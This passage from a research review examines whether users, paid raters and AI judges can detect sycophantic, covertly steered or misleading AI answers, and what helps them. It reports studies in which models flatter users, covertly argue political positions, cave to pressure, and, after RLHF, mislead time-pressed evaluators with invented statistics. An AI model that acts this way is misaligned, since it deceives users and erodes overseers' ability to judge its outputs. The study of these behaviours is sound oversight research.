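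In both experiments, people rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In their own words, some described it as "objective", "fair" or free from bias, and such comments were as common for the flattering model as for the critical one. The version of the work that Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published in *Science* included three experiments and 2,405 people. Stanford University (2026) reports the same result for perceived objectivity and infers that users couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

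The live experiment doesn't fully support that inference. Cheng and colleagues told the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so both models were steered, in opposite directions. People rated the flattering and critical models as equally objective, but we can't tell from this how often they would have called an even-handed model biased. The experiment with imaginary disputes has a better baseline, because its critical response matched the community's verdict.

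The equal ratings are also slightly surprising. Going by the research on slanted opinions, the critic should have looked more biased than the flatterer, because it contradicted the user. Perhaps people find criticism from a machine somewhat more credible because they expect machines to be agreeable. Or the measure may have been too coarse, because counting the people who mention objectivity in a written comment misses anyone who had doubts but didn't bring them up.

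People may know about flattery in general and still miss its effect on them. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University that users are aware that models flatter but don't realise that it is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Even knowing that a particular compliment is empty may not help. In "Silicon sycophants", an experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass from about 30 years ago, people who knew that a computer was flattering them responded to the flattery anyway, according to The Transmitter.

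### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, participants are certain to see steered responses, because the researchers choose the topic or recruit people with a conflict to discuss. They then measure the effect within minutes. In ordinary use, a chatbot's hidden position on a policy would show only when the user brings up that policy.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their mind.

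Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error on each figure would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier views. The covert effect could therefore be zero and is unlikely to be much more than a third of the open effect.

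This large, preregistered experiment is the best evidence against alarm about covert political steering. It lasted for weeks, and people used the chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument.

Other work supports this conclusion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for a side with models that only gave information, with whatever lean they naturally had. The instructed models shifted people's political positions, but the natural lean had no detectable effect. The result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that studies have found AI more persuasive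 than expert humans but that there is no sign of this in real politics. That argument is weaker for covert steering, which is meant to leave few signs, so a field experiment that measures attitudes directly is better evidence.

We can't tell from the attitude figures whether people noticed the slant. The shift would be close to zero if people spotted the argument and dismissed it, missed it and weren't persuaded, or rarely discussed the topic. The covert effect was about 9% of the open one, and rare discussion alone could explain that gap. If only 9% of the covert group discussed the policy with the chatbot, and the covert argument moved them as much as the open conversation moved the other group, the average effect would match the one observed. At the other extreme, everyone might have discussed it and hardly changed their minds.

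Secrecy probably has little effect on how persuasive an argument is. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and their belief still fell by about 9 points on average. Evidence did matter, since an AI told to avoid facts and reasoned argument did much worse. If this also applies to policy, the open conversation worked better than eight weeks of covert argument mainly because it gave everyone a full case, and a user who noticed the covert argument might have been persuaded anyway.

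### Too weak or too rare to matter

Some steers may go unnoticed because there is very little to notice. If a policy comes up once in eight weeks, the user sees only one answer that could reveal the slant or change their mind. Making a steer milder or less frequent makes it harder to catch but also less effective, so a steer that an overseer misses for this reason does little harm to the individual user.

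The total harm can still be large. A shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would change the answers of a million people, enough to decide a close referendum, and none of them would have reason to suspect it. An experiment with about a thousand people in each group is too small to distinguish a 1-point effect from no effect.

The result also comes from only one economic policy, and the conditions were unfavourable to the steer in two ways. First, users had limited exposure to it. A user who asks a shop's assistant for a recommendation brings up the steered topic every time, which may be why Salvi and colleagues found such large effects on book choices in a single session. Exposure is just as regular when the steer affects any other assistant's main job, such as a hiring tool's ratings of candidates or a news assistant's choice of stories.

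The other is that the chatbot argued against what each person already believed. Jakesch and colleagues found that people notice a slant most readily when it opposes their own views. People also know their own side's arguments and can use them to resist. They have far fewer arguments to use when they have no opinion yet, for example about a new technology or a local planning dispute. They may not resist at all when the AI steers them further toward something they already believe.

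Flattery has the advantage on both counts because it agrees with the user and can occur in any conversation in which people describe something they have done. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, participants became more certain that they had been right after only eight rounds of flattery.

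## How sensitive are the raters whose judgments train models?

If a rater misses a chatbot's flattery, training can pass it on to everyone who uses the finished model, whereas the harm from a user missing it is mostly limited to that user. Raters do have some advantages, because they usually see two answers, are paid to judge them and have no personal stake in the conversation. The most direct test of their sensitivity would give working raters a mix of steered and unsteered answers and calculate d′, but nobody seems to have published one. The evidence comes instead from experiments on how well raters remember their choices, how consistently they score answers and which features of a text sway them.

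### Raters who defended a choice they hadn't made

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues described an experiment in which people chose between photographs of two faces and then explained their choice. On some trials, the researchers secretly handed them the photograph they had not chosen. People noticed only 13% of these swaps as they happened. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness."

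Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people doing a rater's job. Fifty people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, each judged 20 pairs of short AI replies. The pairs came from a public dataset of human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training. After ten of their choices, participants saw a new page with a single reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and had to explain why it was better. In four of the ten cases, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

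Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Eleven of the 50 participants made all 18 objections. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the undetected share, but the uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because each person contributed four swaps.

| What the explanation did | Number of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 (9.0%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
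| Described the reply the person had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen reply contained |
| Described the reply the person had rejected | 42 (21.0%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the rejected reply contained |
| Was too vague to match either reply | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 explanations based on the rejected reply are the clearest cases of choice blindness. One participant picked a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected reply, which said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

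The 69 explanations that matched the original choice are harder to classify. These participants remembered what they had liked, but they may not have read the new page closely, or may have seen the mismatch and said nothing. Nine people who never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues, correctly, that unspoken doubts make no difference to training, because a platform records only the choice. But they do matter for measuring sensitivity, since raters who are reluctant to object need a different remedy from raters who can't see the difference.

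Wu looked for objections only on swapped trials, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If participants had wrongly objected to 1% of their genuine choices, d′ would be about 1.0 and c about 1.8. That would mean they could recognise their own choices moderately well but needed strong evidence before contradicting the screen. Someone who sees a mismatch on a survey website might reasonably blame their own memory.

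The experiment tests whether people remember a choice rather than whether they perceive bias, and several features made the swaps hard to catch. Participants could no longer see the two replies side by side, while professional platforms often keep both on screen. The replies were short and unfamiliar, and many pairs were close in quality. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The sample was small, at fifty people, and professional raters might do better.

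The results cast doubt on the obvious safeguard of asking raters to explain their choices. If people can give a sensible reason for a choice they never made, a sensible reason for a real choice is weak evidence of what caused it. A rater swayed by flattery might sincerely write that the answer was clearer. Wu found that explanations for undetected swaps didn't differ in length or timing from genuine ones, so a platform couldn't use either to tell them apart.

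### AI judges with a false record of their choice

Wu also tested 15 AI models as substitute raters, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and gave reasons for its choices. Wu then calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases.

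Unlike the human participants, these models still had their original choice and reasons in the conversation. When Wu had them begin by giving only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false statement rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, while six still rejected it nearly every time. Wu concludes that some models detect a swap only by comparing it with their earlier wording.

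Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message stated the model's choice correctly but called the other reply much better and told the model to reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid data, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases. These switches weren't failures to notice a misreported choice, since the message reported it correctly, but a developer who questions an AI judge's verdict may get agreement instead of a second opinion. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, which could behave differently.

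### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Preference labels can be wrong by accident. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which a scoring bug went unnoticed for months. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

To measure the damage from wrong labels, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from the Anthropic dataset after reversing a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The test set of 8,552 other pairs kept its original labels. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by the margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. Wu estimated from a fitted curve that the margin halves when 16.3% of labels are reversed for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% are reversed for one with 2 billion.

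Accuracy on pairs, the usual check on a reward model, revealed much less. These are the small model's results:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the reward model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Accuracy counts whether the preferred answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose raters prefer an answer with probability p, and a share s of labels is then reversed at random. The recorded preference becomes

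p′ = ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½).

If 10% of labels are reversed, a 75% preference becomes 70%. More generally, reversing a share s of the labels multiplies each preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2s. As long as s is below 50%, no preference crosses 50%, so a reward model with enough data would still rank every pair correctly. For close pairs, the score gap shrinks by the same factor, so it halves when s is 25%, which is between Wu's two estimates.

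A halved margin is not necessarily harmful, because if every score gap shrank in proportion, the developer could get the same final model by weakening the penalty that limits training. The changed choices in the table are better evidence of damage. At 10%, the reward model's choice went from right to wrong on about six pairs in 100 and from wrong to right on about five, so accuracy barely changed. Some of these changes would probably have occurred anyway, because two reward models trained on the same data rarely rank every pair the same way.

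The original labels also contained many errors. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's raters on only about 63% of pairs. If both groups were equally reliable and erred independently, each was wrong about 25% of the time, which is higher than Wu's estimate of 10–15%. If the error rate was already 25%, reversing another 10% of labels would raise it only to 30%.

Wu also checked whether a damaged reward model selects worse answers. Another model generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the reply it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The improvement over a random pick shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every damaged reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates rose, so a developer watching only those scores would see steady progress.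 The scores rose because the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of two.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps changed the small model's choice on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps changed it on 40%, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong. Wu's explanation is that close pairs have more influence on the reward model once it has learned the obvious distinctions. Each pair adjusts the model in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the model already assigns to the recorded choice, so a correctly labelled pair with a score gap of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, while one with no gap has a weight of 0.5.

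This explanation is incomplete, because by the same formula a reversed pair with a gap of 3 has a weight of 0.95. Perhaps correct labels on moderately difficult pairs outweigh the reversed labels on obvious ones, whereas few other pairs contain the fine distinctions needed to judge close pairs. Wu's experiment doesn't test this. Either way, the result is discouraging for catching small steers, because two answers that differ only by a slight lean make a close pair, and raters are most likely to err on close pairs.

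### Errors that point the same way

Wu's reversed labels favoured no particular kind of answer, but raters' errors can consistently favour one, and then even a few errors can change what a model learns. Suppose that careful raters would choose a flattering answer over a plain one half the time. If 10% of labels flip at random, about five of flattery's wins in every 100 comparisons become losses and five losses become wins, so it still wins half the time. If raters mistakenly favour flattery in five comparisons out of 100 and never make the opposite mistake, it wins 55% of the time. Only 5% of the labels are wrong, but in the earlier illustration of preference training, the same 55% preference could lead a model to flatter in 88% of its answers.

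Collecting more data fixes only the first problem. With 100,000 comparisons, chance would move the flattering answer's share by only about 0.16 percentage points, so a reward model would almost certainly learn a five-point lean. Checking the model's accuracy wouldn't help if the same raters labelled the test pairs, because their labels would share the lean and a model that learned it would score better.

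*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this pattern for length. In preference datasets, the preferred answers are slightly more likely to be long, and training greatly amplifies this bias. In work the paper reviews, two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length also lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters favour the longer answer.

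Reward models can also have stronger biases than the people whose judgments they are trained to predict. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did, but favoured sycophantic answers about as much. AI models used as judges favoured both vague and sycophantic answers more than people did.

### The same answer, different scores

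Some of the disagreement in ratings comes from individuals who rate the same answer differently at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually refers to training on raters' preferences. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which people around the world chatted with 21 models and scored the models' answers out of 100. One participant gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

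Ghafouri and colleagues analysed 44 cases in which a person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points, but they selected these cases for their large gaps, so the average doesn't describe ordinary consistency. The same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 near-identical pairs (20%), which is a better guide to it.

They classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where the content gave people no basis for a real preference. In 14 others, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For instance, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. But PRISM's participants scored up to four models' answers to each opening message. The same greeting could deserve 100 next to three poor replies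 and 50 next to three better ones, so some of these gaps may come from the comparison rather than the lack of a preference.

The researchers also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

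Less consistent raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, so averaging across raters does not remove such errors. Excluding these raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, because the scale stops at 100, so random errors on an extremely harmful request can only lower its score. In either case, noisy raters can make harmful content look milder in the training data.

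The researchers found no personal characteristics that reliably predicted which raters would be inconsistent. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by hiring a different type of person, but giving every rater a few repeated items would help identify the inconsistent ones.

### The pull of length and confidence

Length is one of the best-studied features that sway raters in the same direction. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 PRISM answers scored by 1,396 people. Among answers to the same prompt, each extra standard deviation of length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer. The equivalent figures were 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. People also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, but that judgment had almost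 no connection with the density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how much information a text contains.

Favouring longer answers may be reasonable. Half of the answers in PRISM were 57 words or shorter, and more participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones. Those who had asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their scores, so people had some insight into their own preferences.

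Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating length from quality in *JudgmentBench*. They had practising lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The better document was nearly always the longer one. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the weaker document in pairs that 12 of the lawyers had already judged, and had those lawyers judge the pairs again. The replacement was longer than the better document by about as much as the original had been shorter. The lawyers chose the better document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

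If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, these lawyers would choose the better of two equally long documents 57% of the time. That corresponds to a d′ of 0.25, about the same as the average lie detector's. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range from barely above chance to 63%. The rewritten documents may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were partly responding to quality. Still, despite their legal experience, the lawyers were clearly drawn to the longer document when it was meant to be worse.

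*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) also found that the winning answers in comparisons on clinical cases were systematically longer than the losing ones, and that preference was negatively associated with safety-critical quality. The preference for longer answers varies between datasets, however. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

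A confident tone can also hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, then had online workers mark factual errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The workers missed errors overall, and they missed more in the assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The workers seem to have shifted their criterion, demanding more evidence before calling a confident statement wrong.

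Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. If tone did raise them, training on those scores would teach models to sound confident, and that would make their errors harder for the next raters to find. Hosking and colleagues reported what they called preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, which was trained on human preferences, was more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality.

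### Did training teach a model to mislead its evaluators?

The best-known experiment on this possibility is now disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. A reward model scored the arguments during training. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers to judge answers from before and after this training. The readers had three minutes per answer and earned a bonus for correct judgments.

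Training barely improved the model's answers, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from general chatbot preferences. Wen and colleagues call this share the false-positive rate because they treat a correct answer as the signal. For an overseer looking for errors, accepted wrong answers are misses, and the hit rate, or share of wrong answers caught, fell from 59% to 35% in the first case. In a parallel test, ten students checking computer programs accepted 29.6% of the faulty ones before the model's training and 47.9% afterwards.

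The readers said some of the trained model's arguments persuaded them with statistics, which turned out to be invented. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the untrained model had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Readers used the full three minutes with both models, so they hadn't become lazier. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, far more than most people can read in that time.

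Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the answers and the argument but none of the passage, so it could judge only whether the argument sounded right. A model trained this way can learn to be persuasive but has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

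They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle to learning. But reward didn't rise while accuracy fell, as it had originally, so the older model or its prompts must have contributed to that pattern.

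Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, meant to imitate human evaluators who don't have time to check a long source. They said they never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deception, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and have to shorten them. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper presented its setup as ordinary practice without mentioning these restrictions. This objection is fair, because a reader would take the results as a forecast of what standard training does.

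The critique did not rerun the human study, so it does not overturn the finding that readers under time pressure accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to satisfy a poorly informed judge. The dispute is over how often real training creates such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. Testing the corrected model on human readers would show whether its remaining errors are also harder to catch.

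## What helps an individual overseer: reference answers, warnings and AI assistance

The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes to check each answer against a long passage. An organisation could give its overseers more help, such as an honest answer for comparison, a warning, training, an AI assistant or extra time. Any of these might make overseers better at telling biased answers from honest ones, or might only make them more suspicious of both.

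### An honest answer to compare with

Eshuijs and colleagues tested how well people recognise manipulation when they have an honest answer for comparison. Three annotators per question saw an honest and a manipulative answer side by side. In nine categories of manipulation, they ranked the manipulative answer as more manipulative for 83 of 90 questions (92%).

That figure is for the three annotators together. Individual ratings put the two answers in the right order only 77% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of √2 × z(0.77), or about 1.0. A typical annotator was therefore barely above the usual threshold of 0.95, even with an honest answer on the screen. Averaging three independent judgments of equal quality multiplies d′ by √3, to 1.8, which predicts the right order in 90% of cases, close to the observed figure.

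The annotators also agreed poorly about individual items. Krippendorff's α was 0.23, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected if their ratings were shuffled across items. Annotators can disagree on scores and still rank answers well, because people use rating scales differently. Suppose one annotator gives the honest answer 20 and the manipulative one 40, while another gives them 60 and 80. They rank the answers identically, but α for these four scores is −0.2. Even for rankings, α can be low when most people are right. If every annotator had the same 77% chance of ranking any pair correctly, α would be about 0, because the expected agreement would be the same for every pair.

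The 92% also overstates people's accuracy because Eshuijs and colleagues left out the four hardest categories. If people were only guessing in those, the figure for all 13 categories would be 79%. Leaving out the lowest-scoring categories can raise the average even when all categories are equally difficult. With ten questions per category and a true success rate of 85% in each, the best nine of 13 would average about 90% by chance.

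Ten questions are also too few to draw a firm conclusion about any one category, such as answers that promote AI assistance. Even if annotators ranked all ten pairs in that category correctly, their true success rate could be as low as 69%.

Eshuijs and colleagues tested how much the comparison itself adds by using the same AI judges with and without it. To produce the comparison, they altered the tested model's internal activity as it wrote to make its answer more honest. Diallo and colleagues had used a similar method to change emotional tone. Eshuijs and colleagues needed only one example to work out the alteration. The judge then saw the original answer alongside the more honest one.

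The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.893 to 0.946 for one judge and from 0.859 to 0.929 for another. This area doesn't depend on how readily a judge flags answers, so the judges had become more sensitive, not just more suspicious. In the equal-variance model, d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.3 for the first judge and from 1.5 to 2.1 for the second. If the first judge wrongly flagged 10% of honest answers both times, its hit rate would rise from 68% to 84%.

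The alternative answer made detection worse in some other tests. If the supposedly honest answer is clumsy or is also biased, the judge may blame the original for the difference. AI judges also have weaknesses that a better comparison won't fix. For example, some readily accept a false record of what they chose.

This method needs access to the model's internals, so it suits developers and auditors of open models. Ordinary users could ask a different company's model instead. If they suspect that a particular name matters, they could also repeat the question in a new conversation with the names swapped. The person weighing an offer from Anthropic could do this and compare the two reading lists. But one swap is weak evidence. At the rates Betley and colleagues found for "Crafting a Job", the paper would appear only in the list for joining Anthropic 43% of the time, only in the list for leaving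 it 8% of the time, and in both or neither the rest of the time.

### Warnings

Producing an honest alternative takes work for every question, but one warning can cover them all. Warnings did not help users of biased autocomplete, and many shoppers chose promoted books despite a warning and "Sponsored" labels. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with an AI instructed to change their minds. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle.

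Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and covered housing policy. The second used Grok 4.5 and covered 15 topics from a long-running American election survey. In the second, some participants also read an extra notice of which position the AI would argue for.

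Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), but the true reduction is probably smaller. On a 100-point scale, unwarned participants moved by an average of 8.4 points, and warnings reduced the change by an average of 2.1 points, about a quarter as much. That ratio isn't a reliable estimate either, because the two averages weight the topics differently, but it is well below half.

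Averaging percentages may explain much of the gap. The second experiment had about 27 people per topic in each group, so chance strongly affected how far each group moved. Suppose a warning really cuts a shift from 10 points to 7. If the unwarned group happens to move 14 points, the warning seems to cut the shift by 50%. If it moves only 6, the warning seems to increase the shift by 17%. The standard formula gives the first estimate roughly ten times the weight of the second, because it treats the first as about three times as precise. The weighted average is then a 44% reduction, although the real reduction is 30%.

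The evidence that the warning had some effect is much firmer. In the first experiment, it reduced the shift by 1.8 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.9. It is less clear how the warning changed people's judgment, because Orchinik and Rand measured influence rather than detection, and every AI in their experiments was trying to persuade. Participants may have become better at recognising selective arguments, or they may have started to discount whatever the AI told them, in which case a warned user would also learn less from an even-handed assistant that corrected a mistake.

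Orchinik and Rand found that the warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100, and the interval excludes a fall of more than about 2.4. That counts against a broad loss of confidence, but people can keep their general opinion of AI and still be guarded in the conversation that follows a warning. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable extra benefit, which is slightly surprising if the warning works by helping people spot the slant. But the AI's first reply would have made its side obvious, and the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The study had no group that got the warning and then talked to a balanced AI, which would help show whether the warning helps people spot slant or makes them more suspicious in general. Salvi and colleagues' book experiment also lacked such a group, so the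 rise in reported bias among warned shoppers could be extra suspicion.

In *Just the Facts*, telling conspiracy believers the AI's aim did not detectably change its effect on them, but the comparison included only 132 people who knew the aim and 333 who did not. The researchers had planned for slightly larger groups, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting whether knowing the aim halved the effect, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. Presenting the conversation as a debate did not detectably weaken the effect either.

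The two results may also differ because the topics did. There are reasonable arguments on both sides of housing policy, so someone who learns that an AI is giving only one side has good reason to discount its case. Most popular conspiracy theories have strong evidence against them, and that evidence is just as strong when it comes from a source with an agenda. People who respond to a warning in the first case but not the second would be showing good judgment. But the experiments also used different warnings and measures, so they don't establish that the topics explain the difference.

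### Training

Training can teach people what to look for, as well as warn them to be careful. Much of the evidence comes from games about fake news. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* introduce players to techniques for spreading misinformation, on the theory that a weak dose of manipulation builds resistance, as a vaccine does. In most evaluations, people rated true and fake news items before and after playing, and the evaluators compared the average ratings.

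Comparisons of that kind can make a user who has only become more suspicious look more skilled. Suppose a user catches 40% of steered answers and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones, for a d′ of about 1.0. Training then lowers the user's criterion by half a standard deviation without changing d′. The user now catches 60% of steered answers but also flags 22% of fair ones. Subtracting false alarms from hits would still suggest an improvement, from 30 points to 38.

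Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of the two games using ROC curves. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players became no better at telling them apart and only rated all news as less credible. That could do harm, since people who reject sound medical advice may be worse off than people who believe a silly rumour. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham explain that the same data could result from a shift in players' criterion or from the games making every item look more dubious, which would shift both bell curves together.

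A larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. It found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination across 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. One of the team, Sander van der Linden, is a leading advocate of this kind of training, but 33 experiments should count for more than five. The design of the training may matter too. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, report that adding exercises with feedback improved players' judgment. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people learned which AI assistants to trust only when they were told the correct answers.

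It is uncertain whether such training would help with steered AI outputs. The games teach people to recognise particular techniques, but in Sabour and colleagues' experiment an AI adviser with a hidden objective worked about as well without prescribed tactics. People trained to recognise such tactics might become overconfident about resisting an adviser that doesn't use them.

Developers could train raters directly on steered answers. A model can write steered and even-handed answers to the same questions, giving developers as many practice items as they need, with known solutions. Raters would learn from feedback, and developers could measure their sensitivity (d′) before and after training. The practice items would need to include steers toward many different things, or raters might learn only to distrust the brands and opinions in the exercises.

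### Arguments for both sides

An AI assistant could also help an overseer by arguing against an answer as well as for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people who had to decide whether to believe an AI on subjects they knew little about. The task involved errors rather than steers, but both require the overseer to work out when not to accept what the AI says.

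Each participant answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers had already put the questions directly to the AI, GPT-3.5, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants gave a first guess, then chatted with the AI and answered again. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. Half of them read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers before the chat.

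People were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% of the time afterwards. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer. The table shows the combined responses of the two groups. The first row is an estimate from the rounded accuracy figure.

| AI's original answer | Person gave the same answer | Person gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right (576 cases) | about 473 | about 103 |
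| Wrong (192 cases) | 120 | 72 |

If we count disagreement with the AI as a report that it was wrong, people had a hit rate of 38% and a false-alarm rate of 18%, which gives a d′ and a criterion of about 0.6 each. They could partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they were correct only 41% of the time when they overruled the AI.

Even this overstates their skill. In 20 of the 72 successful cases, the AI supported the correct answer, so the person only had to agree with it. Another 12 were slips, lucky guesses or similar. In the remaining 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the right answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently or one that is consistently mistaken. A steered answer may not contain contradictions either.

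Reading both arguments made people defer less to the AI. Someone who started out undecided would typically end up about 74% confident in the AI's original answer, compared with 83% without the arguments. When the AI was wrong, people who had read both sides were significantly more accurate. Their overall accuracy was also higher, at 73% compared with 69%, but that difference could be due to chance.

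It is hard to tell whether this is better sensitivity or just more suspicion. Recchia and colleagues had planned to test whether both-sided arguments would widen the gap between how far people moved toward right answers and how far they moved toward wrong ones. They found no significant widening, which would fit people simply becoming more sceptical of everything the AI told them. But they also found no matching loss of accuracy when the AI was right, which may be a sign of real improvement. The accuracy gain when the AI was wrong came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating.

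Opposing arguments might help more with steered advice than they did here, because they can supply what the original answer omitted. A customer could ask the kettle assistant for the best case for each of the other four sellers. This would work less well if the assistant argued more weakly for those sellers, which a customer would struggle to notice. Using a different company's model for the opposing case would reduce that risk.

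### Time to look things up

Participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources, so Recchia and colleagues ran a second study under better conditions. They hired 106 freelancers, screened for reliability, to work on 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools. They reported their confidence before seeing the answer, after reading it and after the research.

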